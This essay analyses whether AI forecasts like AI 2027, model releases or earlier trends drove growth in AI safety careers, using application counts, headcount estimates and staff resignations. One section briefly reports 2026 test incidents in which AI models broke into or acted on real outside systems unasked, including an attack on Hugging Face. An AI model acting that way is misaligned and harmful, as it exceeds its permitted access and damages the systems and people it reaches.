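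80,000 Hours reported that by mid-2025 its job board had begun to highlight AGI roles and its advisers were approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Its website had a new section on AI, with articles on dangers such as AI-enabled power grabs.

80,000 Hours' stronger focus on AI affected the number of people entering the field less than it might seem. Its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI risk, so the shift changed its website and podcast more than its advising. Because its advertisements were not attracting promising users cheaply enough, it also decided to cut its marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million, and so was paying to reach fewer people.

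80,000 Hours' job board offers some evidence that people found new jobs. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports about 181 new placements attributable to the board, based on a survey of 91 organisations. The board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. The number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024. Newcomers drawn in by forecasts could explain that growth, but so could a slow job market or AI tools that make applications easier to write. The figures also cover more than safety work, because the board still listed jobs in other fields.

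#### Objections from its own community

80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its readers care most about global poverty or animal welfare. Even one commenter who worked full-time on AI was disappointed, arguing that the movement's central organisations should not commit entirely to one cause when people disagreed so much about which mattered most. About 30% of those who identified with the movement had said in a survey that they would not have joined if it had not focused on their own top cause. The commenter also pointed out that although timelines to AGI had shortened, it was no clearer that AGI would be an existential threat.

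Messinger agreed that the change could be a mistake, either because 80,000 Hours had misjudged the danger or because the change would drive away part of its audience. But she wanted organisations to act on their beliefs, and the staff's beliefs had changed. Someone else complained that the tone amounted to "AI risk is really bad and urgent let's go all in". The head of the web programme, who had reviewed the text, accepted that it should have shown more awareness of the downsides.

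The survey figure suggests how the new strategy could have reduced the number of people entering the field. 80,000 Hours used to attract people with a general interest in doing good, some of whom later chose AI. If an organisation devoted to AGI never attracts them, the field loses people who didn't start out with short timelines, though the loss would take years to show.

#### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

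Through January 2026, 80,000 Hours described AGI as plausible "by 2030" on its page about the strategy. It has since changed this to "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still finds 2030 plausible but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the first half of the 2030s than before then. It gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

80,000 Hours did not change its strategy when the expected date of AGI changed. It had warned that it would need a good reason to reverse course, and in early 2026 it was still growing and hiring. Its belief that AGI might come fairly soon clearly mattered, but the exact year seems to have mattered much less, since ten years was close enough to justify the same plan. The date may matter more to an individual. Someone choosing between a fellowship and a five-year doctorate could decide differently if they expected AGI in 2035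 rather than 2030.

### Two films, about a forecast and an incident

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours released a 34-minute film about AI 2027, the first on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views and got nearly two million in a week. Its second film, released in October, was about a real incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The hoped-for and actual view counts come from *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), and the release dates come from the organisation's updates.

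| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 9 July 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes as a share of views | About 4% | About 5.7% |
| Views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |

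As a rough comparison, the same people made both films on similar budgets, and the film about a forecast drew more than three times as many views as the film about an event.

The AI 2027 film's three-month head start explains little of the gap in views. The film passed three million views in its first month, while the MechaHitler film had not reached that number after almost three months. The AI 2027 film also got more views on most days after the MechaHitler film came out.

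Other differences are harder to discount. The AI 2027 film launched a new channel, and a second film is less of a novelty. 80,000 Hours promoted the first film in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. Messinger also thought that the first film had a stronger emotional climax, while the second trailed off. The second film was about Musk's chatbot, which was bound to annoy some people for political reasons. However, Hank Green, a popular YouTuber, warmly recommended the second film, although Messinger saw no clear effect on its view count.

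Results from other channels suggest that the subject contributed a lot to the success of 80,000 Hours' video. The BBC World Service's video about AI 2027 did far better than its usual videos, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan was about eight times as successful as her average. Neither had 80,000 Hours' presenter or production team. However, Messinger chose these examples to explain a success, and she would have been less likely to notice videos about AI 2027 that flopped.

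We could learn little about the effect of model releases from even a perfect comparison of these two films. The MechaHitler incident was a chatbot misbehaving, and an engineer might react quite differently to a new model that can do an afternoon's programming. The AI 2027 film also used real releases. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, told viewers that one of the scenario's early predictions had already come true, because OpenAI and Anthropic had launched AI agents in May. The recent releases made the forecast more believable, and the forecast gave viewers an idea of where such releases might lead, so the two reinforced each other.

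#### Did the viewers do anything?

The video programme aimed partly to cause career changes, but 80,000 Hours had not chosen any measures of success when it reviewed the programme in 2025. That December, Messinger wrote that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". When a reader asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it would know, Messinger replied in January 2026 that the team still had no final measure, so "we don't know how much impact we're having". Messinger hoped for more clarity within two quarters.

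She estimated that an hour of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. On that scale, the 1.4 million hours spent watching the AI 2027 film were worth between 0.03 and 3 times that year's reading. That range is too wide to show whether fellowships filled because of the film.

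At the end of the film, Floyd described a community of people working on the problem, said there were "not nearly enough of them yet", and pointed viewers to courses and jobs in the video's description. The average view covered 29% of the film, so at most 29% of views reached the end. That maximum would still be more than two million complete views.

Later updates report more views but don't show whether viewers changed their behaviour. Messinger and Floyd (2026) report in *New Video* that the AI 2027 film had passed 10 million views by March 2026. They thought the team could have made the next steps clearer in its earlier films, and had built a new web page to help viewers choose what to do. The organisation's half-year update also reports on the films' audience, but not on what viewers did next. The problem is common in the field. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* argues that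 people in AI safety put very little effort into measuring their impact, compared with charities working on global health.

Viewers who acted may have thought the forecast was more confident than AI 2027's writers intended. A reader commenting on the original post of *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* objected that the film had not made clear how much AI 2027's dates depended on its writers' judgement. The film featured experts who disagreed, including one who expected things to happen around 2031, and Floyd told viewers that events were very unlikely to follow the story exactly. But his first takeaway was that AGI could arrive soon, and he warned that the window for action was "narrowing quickly".

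### Forecasts that shape the events they predict

A forecast that changes what people do may also change whether it comes true. Huang and Dai made this argument at length in Reboot. Huang compared it to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts so much money that the technology wins its market. She thought that a detailed story by people known for good forecasts can make one future seem inevitable, and that people who feel the future happens to them are less likely to try to change it.

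A footnote in AI 2027, quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, acknowledges that people sometimes publish a prediction in the hope of making it come true, and continues, "We emphatically are not doing this". The writers hoped the scenario would turn out wrong. If it persuaded enough capable people to work on safety, it might even help prevent what it described.

The danger is that AI 2027 persuades other people too. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that AI companies might use it in their pitches to investors and spend the money on going faster. They might also use its story of a race with China to justify cutting corners on safety. He said this kept him up at night "a bit". He was much less worried that AI models would learn to seize power by reading the scenario in their training data. If a company's safety depended on keeping frightening stories away from its models, he argued, nobody should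 trust those models anyway.

He had two answers to the worry about companies. The first was that they would find some other excuse for what they already wanted to do, so AI 2027 made little difference to them. The second was that the public needed to know where AI was heading. He said keeping quiet would be like seeing a bus head for a cliff and warning no one, for fear that the driver would hit the accelerator.

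The first answer is also a problem for the claim that the scenario moved people into safety work. If companies would have found another reason to speed up, an engineer who was already worried about AI might have found another reason to apply for a fellowship. But AI companies are under constant financial and competitive pressure to move fast, whereas an engineer with a good job can put off a career change for years. A deadline is therefore more likely to make a difference to an undecided engineer than to a company.

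Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had in some sense only put into words what experts already thought. Dozens of people could have written it, he said, but they were busy with their jobs. He also said many people at AI companies expected something like AI 2027. Outsiders could try each new model on the day it came out, but they would not have learned from it what its makers expected to build next.

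## The case that the model releases moved them

AI company leaders were giving short timelines in public before either of the spring forecasts appeared. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three. Wiblin collected these remarks a year later to show how strongly the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had affected people inside the companies. Counted from the start of 2025, Hassabis's and Amodei's estimates run from 2027 to 2030. Kokotajlo's median when AI 2027 came out was 2028, so that would not have surprised anyone who followed industry news.

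### What o1 and o3 changed

Earlier language models lacked the thinking time that o1 and o3 had, so they more or less had to answer with the first thing that came up. OpenAI had also trained the new models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check the answer, so the models improved most in mathematics, logic and programming. Wiblin, who got very excited at the time, recalls that they "could suddenly do so many things" that the previous generation had failed at badly.

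Benchmarks support that impression. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until September 2024, when o1 came out, and two to three times faster after that. Wiblin reports this in the July 2026 follow-up and adds that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

Aschenbrenner's essays came out three months before o1, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of a forecast and a release. Wiblin dates the spread of short timelines to late 2024 and early 2025, after the reasoning models came out. If he is right, the general mood did not change over the summer, when people could already read a forecast that named a year, but it did change soon after the models were released. That order of events favours the releases as the cause, though it rests on one person's memory, and long essays take time to circulate.

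AI 2027 was not a reaction to these models. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2027 before o1 appeared, and he moved it later once both models were known. The models may still explain why so many other people were ready to believe him.

Inferring a short timeline to AGI from o1's skill at competitive programming also required predicting that training on checkable problems would carry over to messier work. Many people in the industry hoped it would, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening, as the models got much better at coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin adds that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from longer thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing at that rate without far more chips.

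Two engineers could have spent the same week with o1 and formed very different timelines, depending on which of its abilities they expected to carry over to other tasks. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were also making predictions, and they had seen more than the public had but also had products to sell.

### From using a model to changing jobs

Programmers are the best evidence that direct experience is enough to change people's minds, because they can compare a model's work with their own. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a famous programmer, called AI agents slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5 and says that tens of thousands of other programmers had a similar reaction that December. Some shared whole games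 and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. The AI 2027 team was moving its dates later at about the same time, so the programmers' enthusiasm probably didn't come from forecasts.

Wiblin's explanation is that the model had become less likely to fail at any single step in a long chain, until delegating a task was quicker than doing it. If one failure ruins a 100-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks. At 99.5% it finishes about 61%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Someone asking single questions would hardly notice the difference between the first agent and the last, but a programmer delegating long tasks would find that most of them now succeeded. Steady technical progress can therefore feel abrupt to users, and one release may move many more people than an equally large improvement a few months earlier.

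But these programmers had changed their minds about coding agents, which is different from deciding to apply for a safety fellowship. Someone impressed by Opus 4.5's abilities might use it to start a company, or apply for a job at Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026. To choose safety work, a programmer also needs some reason to think that such abilities are dangerous, and using a helpful assistant doesn't provide one. Someone has to make that argument, although it doesn't have to include a date.

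Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, had for years played down colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes, "When ChatGPT came out, the cognitive dissonance became too much." He realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

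The release changed Bengio's view of how soon the danger might come, which it could do because he already knew why AI might be dangerous. The hypothetical engineer who tried o3-mini and then read AI 2027 became receptive after using the model, and the forecast prompted the decision. For Bengio, the arguments came first and the release prompted the decision. He is an unusual convert, and he was recalling his decision almost four years later in a letter meant to persuade others. Still, his account is clear first-hand evidence that a release led someone into safety work, more than two years before either of the spring forecasts.

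### Staff who see the next model first

Employees of AI companies work with new models before the public does, so they need forecasts less than anyone. On 28 July 2026, a large group of them published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The total later passed 1,350.

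The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities", which supports the view that the models themselves were changing people's minds.

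The statement is good evidence that many people close to the models were worried, but much weaker evidence about careers, because signing takes a minute and the signatories were still working for the companies. Their concern about automated research is also central to AI 2027. They may have got it from their work instead, since their employers were openly trying to automate research, but we can't tell from the statement whether the scenario or that work influenced them more.

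#### Leaving a company and entering safety work

Some employees did leave. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation thread of September 2026, he wrote that systems coming soon would be able to hack anything, and that "progress is not slowing". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in the press. He named no published forecast, but he asked researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", an exercise much like reading AI 2027.

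Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He therefore left AI development without moving into safety work, at least at first.

David Robinson was already doing safety work at OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. He explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of each failure rise as the technology becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to have layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.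 He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was "broken". His complaint was about how OpenAI worked, though more capable models made the problem more serious for him.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he cites the speed of progress and several recent incidents, and thinks AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years. He moved because he thought governments would not restrain AI while the most advanced work was "invisible to everyone outside the companies".

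People were leaving over safety before the forecasts and before o1. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. Miles Brundage, who led its work on readiness for AGI, left that October because he expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish freely (*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*). In January 2025 Steven Adler, another safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* traces further exits and the breakup of a second safety team into 2026. These departures are too spread out to follow any one release or forecast, and disagreements with the employer explain them at least as well.

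| Person | Move | Reason given | Change in the number of people doing safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | From deep learning research to reducing AI risk | ChatGPT showed that the field was further along than he had thought | One more |
| Brundage | From OpenAI to nonprofit policy work | Independence and freedom to publish | None |
| Benton | From Anthropic's safety team to METR | Speed of progress, incidents, lack of outside scrutiny | None |
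| Coxon | From training research at Anthropic to outside the industry | Companies racing to superintelligence | None |
| Robinson | Left safety work at OpenAI | Too few safeguards as the stakes rise | One fewer, unless he continues elsewhere |

Bengio's letter, published on 8 October 2026, was partly meant to recruit people like these. He urged employees who truly prioritise safety to leave the leading companies, and said that organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. A researcher in Coxon's position who accepted would add to the number of people in safety work, while a member of a company's safety team would only be changing employers. Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that employees have.

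Most of them stay, including some of the most worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but kept his job. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

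This counts against the view that contact with the models is enough to move people into safety work. The people who build the models have the most contact with them, and it has made many of them afraid without leading them to change jobs. But an outside engineer has less to give up. She wouldn't lose access to an AI company's models by applying for a fellowship, and she may find it easier to act on a smaller worry.

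### When models broke into real systems

Between July and October 2026, companies and outside investigators described incidents in which AI models entered or acted on real outside systems during tests without being asked to. Nolan reports that the incidents had spooked many researchers in the companies. Robinson and Benton cited them as evidence that AI companies were not being careful enough. Coxon was more hopeful, saying that "warning shots" like the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

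Outsiders could only read about these tests, whereas they could try a new product themselves. But the tests were real events, and they provided the evidence of danger that a release usually lacks. A programmer who had watched an agent build an app could now see that a similar agent might break into a company's servers. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the models had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them. Someone who had dismissed AI 2027 as fiction would find these incidents harder to dismiss, even if they were far from its ending.

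They may also have created more openings in policy work. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, cited the incidents in calling for mandatory rules, which people would have to write and enforce.

All these reactions come from people already working on AI or in politics, so they don't show that the incidents raised applications to safety programmes. Any increase would appear first in rounds that were still open in July or opened later. It would be hard to attribute to the incidents alone, because Coxon's resignation and the burst of attention that followed came only two months after the Hugging Face break-in. An organiser would have to ask applicants which of the two they had heard about, and whether they had been planning to apply anyway.

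### When the commentary runs against a release

OpenAI gave GPT-5 to every ChatGPT user in August 2025, so far more people could try it than had read AI 2027. The public saw it as a flop, although it was in line with the existing trend. If releases moved people simply by letting them see what AI can do, GPT-5 should have been one of the most persuasive events of the year.

Wiblin describes two kinds of pessimism that autumn. Journalists and academics were saying that GPT-5 had failed, that progress had more or less stopped, and that AI was useless and unprofitable anyway. People in the industry were discussing interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about what AI still lacked. One often-cited gap was continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills on the job as a new employee does. Wiblin thinks the first view was plainly wrong. The industry's doubts were a serious argument,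 but Opus 4.5 impressed programmers a few months later without any visible progress on continual learning.

GPT-5 probably disappointed people partly because OpenAI had launched the full o3 less than four months earlier, so regular o3 users had less reason to be amazed. Many casual users would not have noticed much difference either, because older models already answered their everyday questions well. They had to learn from someone else whether GPT-5 mattered, and that autumn they mostly heard that it didn't.

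Direct experience can lengthen timelines as well as shorten them, and for a few months it gave the sceptics some support. Karpathy, who was about as expert as users get, was still calling agents slop in October 2025, and other people found them too unreliable to use for anything. His view counts against the reply that casual users don't apply for safety fellowships and that engineers knew better.

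The effect on careers probably depends on how far someone had already moved toward safety work. An engineer who had applied in May, after watching o3 do her job, was unlikely to withdraw because reviewers disliked GPT-5. Someone who was only curious, and who relied on the news to know what a release meant, had a good excuse to wait. Negative commentary would then delay or prevent first applications, mostly among people with little experience of using the models. A forecast could reach the same people by substituting for that experience. For them, AI 2027 and the verdict that GPT-5 had flopped were competing accounts of AI progress that they could not easily judge themselves.

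This makes the second half of 2025 a less clear test than benchmark scores suggest. Models kept improving, but many users were unimpressed until late November. If applications fell that autumn, the cause could be either disappointment with the models or the forecasters' later dates. Continued growth would be more informative, because it would mean that neither had put many applicants off.

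## The case that growth was already under way

Perhaps 2025 was an ordinary year in a field that had been growing quickly since about 2020. If so, people would have kept joining at about the same rate even if METR and Kokotajlo had published nothing and OpenAI had delayed o3 by a year. Nobody can observe what would have happened then, so the argument depends on whether the trend in staff and applicant counts changed that spring. A forecast or a release could have caused such a change, and both explanations become less likely if there was none, provided that the counts could have shown one.

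### Counting the people already in the field

In a January 2026 interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the MATS fellowship, said the field was growing by about 25% a year. His source was an estimate by Stephen McAleese, who in September 2025 put the field at about 600 full-time staff in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's previous estimate, for 2022, was 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. He also fitted a curve to the technical figures since 2010 and found growth of 21% a year.

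McAleese's method largely explains the smoothness of this trend, which looks much older than the forecasts. He listed every safety organisation he could find, about 70 technical ones and nearly 50 others, and estimated each one's present staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. For earlier years, he assumed each organisation had been its present size since its founding. He therefore counted 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010. Someone who was around in 2015 thought at most 30 people anywhere were researching existential risk from AI that year, while McAleese's curve had about 50.

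This assumption makes the curve useless for detecting a jump in 2025. Suppose an organisation had 10 staff from 2021 to 2024 and hired 30 more in the months after AI 2027 was published. McAleese's curve would count 40 staff in every year from 2021, so it would overstate the four earlier years and show no increase in 2025.

The curve rises only when someone founds a new organisation. The five technical organisations on the list that started in 2025 had 24 staff in total, compared with 83 at the fifteen that started in 2024. One reader thought the curve was beginning to flatten, but McAleese replied that it was only September. New organisations are also small and easy to miss, so the 2025 figures could not reliably show either a slump or a surge.

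Comparing the two estimates directly gives much faster growth, from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year. McAleese's 2022 model had also predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, about 120 fewer than he later counted. But his second list included organisations he had left out of the first, so the gap may not reflect an acceleration. Another reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher than the new estimate.

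Other corrections went in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. He had counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. One research group appeared twice, with different numbers. The list also left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that. Errors this large would make an extra 100 people in 2025 undetectable.

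There is little to compare it with in 2026. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That means a few hundred, but it is a rough estimate based on staffing at the AI companies, and the article gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Kidd's interview gives some reason to think that 25% is too low for recent years. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was doubling. McAleese's method assigns this kind of growth, inside existing organisations, to earlier years. The headcount is good evidence that the field was growing before 2025, but it can't show whether hiring sped up that year.

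### Applications for careers advice

Careers advisers hear from people earlier than employers do. 80,000 Hours offers free calls with an adviser, and its application figures go back to 2020.

| Year | Applications for advice | Growth on the year before | Calls held | Applications per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | | 284 | 3.2 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | +141% | 831 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | +158% | 1,423 | 4.0 |
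| 2023 | 7,949 | +40% | 1,507 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | +19% | 1,317 | 7.2 |

Applications rose tenfold in four years, all before METR's post and AI 2027 were published. Growth was therefore already under way, but its rate had been falling since 2022.

The fastest growth also came too early for ChatGPT to explain it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after almost all of that year's increase had happened. Applications grew by 2,286 in 2023, compared with 3,470 the year before. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, may have put some people off in 2023 and hidden part of ChatGPT's effect. Even so, the table shows no sign that growth sped up that year.

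Advertising is a more ordinary explanation. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. Its newsletter doubled from 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later, while applications for advice rose by two-thirds over the same period. The larger audience could account for all the extra applications, even if no one became more worried about AI.

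The organisation published this series before 2025 ended, so the last full year is 2024. Judging by the earlier figures, a normal 2025 would have brought about 10,300 applications if the growth rate had halved again, or about 11,200 if it had stayed at 19%. A count well above that range would suggest that something new had happened.

Even then, the comparison would be poor. In March 2025, the head of the advising team explained in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that applicants not mainly interested in AI would now face a higher bar. Some of them presumably stopped applying, which could hold the total down even if more people wanted to work on AI safety. The organisation also began to cut its advertising that year. The earlier figures include people who wanted advice about global poverty or animal welfare, so they don't show how many people were moving into safety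 work.

### The MATS round that was open when AI 2027 came out

MATS is a better measure, because everyone who applies wants to do research on AI safety or something close to it. Fellows spend about ten weeks working under a mentor, mostly in Berkeley, and many stay on for another six to twelve months. MATS accepted applications for its summer 2025 round from 19 March, the day METR published its post, to 18 April, 15 days after AI 2027 came out and two days after the full o3 launched (MATS, 2025). The AI Futures Project was among the organisations supplying mentors, so a reader who admired the scenario could have applied to work under its writers' colleagues.

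The counts of completed applications for the last three of these rounds come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), and the summer 2023 figures from MATS's review of that summer's programme.

| Round | Applications closed | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Before June 2023 | 461 | 60 | 8 |
| Summer 2024 | 7 April 2024 | 1,184 | 80 to 90 | 13 to 15 |
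| Winter 2024–25 | 6 October 2024 | 878 | 80 to 90 | 10 to 11 |
| Summer 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |

MATS's summer rounds in 2024 and 2025 are easy to compare, because its *Program Overview* gives a 2024 deadline only 11 days earlier in the year than the 2025 one. Applications grew by 23% from 2024 to 2025, compared with 157% from 2023 to 2024, although MATS may have counted applicants differently in 2023. So applications grew much more slowly in the round that overlapped with METR's post, AI 2027 and o3 than in the round that closed before any reasoning model existed.

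The winter round drew 26% fewer applications than the summer round before it, even though it closed four months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out and 24 days after OpenAI launched the early version of o1. This is evidence against either having increased applications, but it is weak because the programme began on 6 January, in the middle of the academic year, and students may prefer the summer.

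The number of people the spring of 2025 brought to MATS depends on how many would have applied anyway. If applications would otherwise have stayed at the previous summer's level, the forecasts and o3 together brought in up to 270 people. But Kidd put the growth in MATS applications at a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year. At the low end of that range, the round would have drawn about 1,660 applications, 200 more than it received. Kidd's rates depend partly on this same round, so they don't independently show what growth was normal. Four rounds, one of them in winter, are too few to choose between these baselines.

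#### Who was missing from the count

Fifteen days is also very little time for a scenario to change someone's career. Applicants had to fill in a general form and then answer questions from each mentor they wanted to work with, and MATS warned that these questions could be quite hard. Most people with no research experience who read AI 2027 in its first two weeks would not have been ready to apply. If the scenario moved them, they would appear in later rounds, or take an introductory course first.

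Others may have started an application and given up. In a comment on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that MATS accepted 4.3% of those who began an application in summer 2025 and about 7% of those who completed every stage. With 98 fellows, that implies roughly 2,300 people began and 1,400 finished. Someone who started an application after reading AI 2027 but later abandoned it would be among the 2,300 but not in the table. A sudden burst of interest would probably show up more clearly in the larger figure.

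Application counts also include repeat applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of applicants in a later round had applied before. By April 2025, MATS had turned down almost 1,900 applications from the previous two rounds. If one in seven of those rejections had led to a new application, the repeat applications would equal the whole increase between the two summers. They can't fully explain the increase, because some summer 2024 applicants were returning too, but a fellowship that rejects most people builds up a supply of future applicants even without forecasts.

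Almost all the growth in applicants between the two summers came from people at master's or doctoral level. The number at master's level rose by about 100 and the number at doctoral level rose from roughly 240 to 390, while the number whose highest degree was a bachelor's stayed at about 520. The more educated applicants were better placed than undergraduates to apply at two weeks' notice, which fits a sudden push from AI 2027 or o3. But MATS was also seeking them out, and three days before the deadline it was still advertising the round on a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms (MATS, 2025). The doctoral share had already risen from 20% to 24% in the winter round, well before either spring forecast.

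#### Other programmes

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety, and its applications might be the best place to look for curious newcomers. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that applications were growing by something like 370% a year, which he thought could not continue. He attributed the growth to "amazing advertising and marketing", which is a third possible cause alongside forecasts and releases. A yearly rate quoted from memory can't show whether the growth began before or after April 2025.

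One related measure changed direction in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that its programmes grew by 20 to 25% that year, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. Its target had been 7.5 to 10%. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that interest in the whole set of ideas around AI safety had been climbing steadily for years. But effective altruism covers much more than AI, and CEA had worked on the quality and reach of its introductory programmes. The growth figure also covers the whole year, including the months after August.

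### More applicants for a limited number of places

Even if AI 2027 or o3 brought in thousands of applicants, they may not have made the field larger. If programmes and employers can take only a limited number of people, extra applicants only raise the rejection rate. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. 80,000 Hours received 67% more applications for advice in 2024 than in 2022 but held fewer calls. It named staffing as the main obstacle to holding more, and now uses an AI system to help sort applications, according to its *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*.

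Jobs show the same pattern. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single position, and that posts in the field can still stay empty for months. Kidd says this is because employers have the money but can't find people who meet their standards. Many teams have very few managers, and he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18 people. New hires who need a lot of supervision make the shortage of managers worse, so organisations look for people who could soon supervise others. Someone who first became worried about AI in April 2025 is unlikely to be one of them.

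In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, mentor applications 2.2-fold, and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of fellowship applications per working researcher doubles about every two years. If this is right, the forecasts of spring 2025 mattered much less to the size of the field than the supply of managers, mentors and salaries.

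The 1.25 figure is somewhat doubtful because it matches the growth rate that Kidd took from McAleese, whose method doesn't capture hiring at existing organisations. Two months after the post, Kidd also gave a lower range for the growth in applications. The two rates probably differ, since acceptance rates fell so far, but nobody knows by how much.

Capacity also grew. MATS had 60 scholars in its main research phase in summer 2023, 63 the following winter according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, and 98 in summer 2025. Places increased almost as fast as applications between the summers of 2024 and 2025, so a fixed limit on places can't explain much about that year.

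MATS's main constraint changed too. In 2023, MATS called mentors' time its main constraint and was short of money. One mentor accepted nobody because none of the applications was good enough. By summer 2025, 115 people had offered to be mentors and 57 took part, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. If the number of experienced researchers who want to mentor has grown, whatever attracted the extra applicants may also have attracted some of the mentors.

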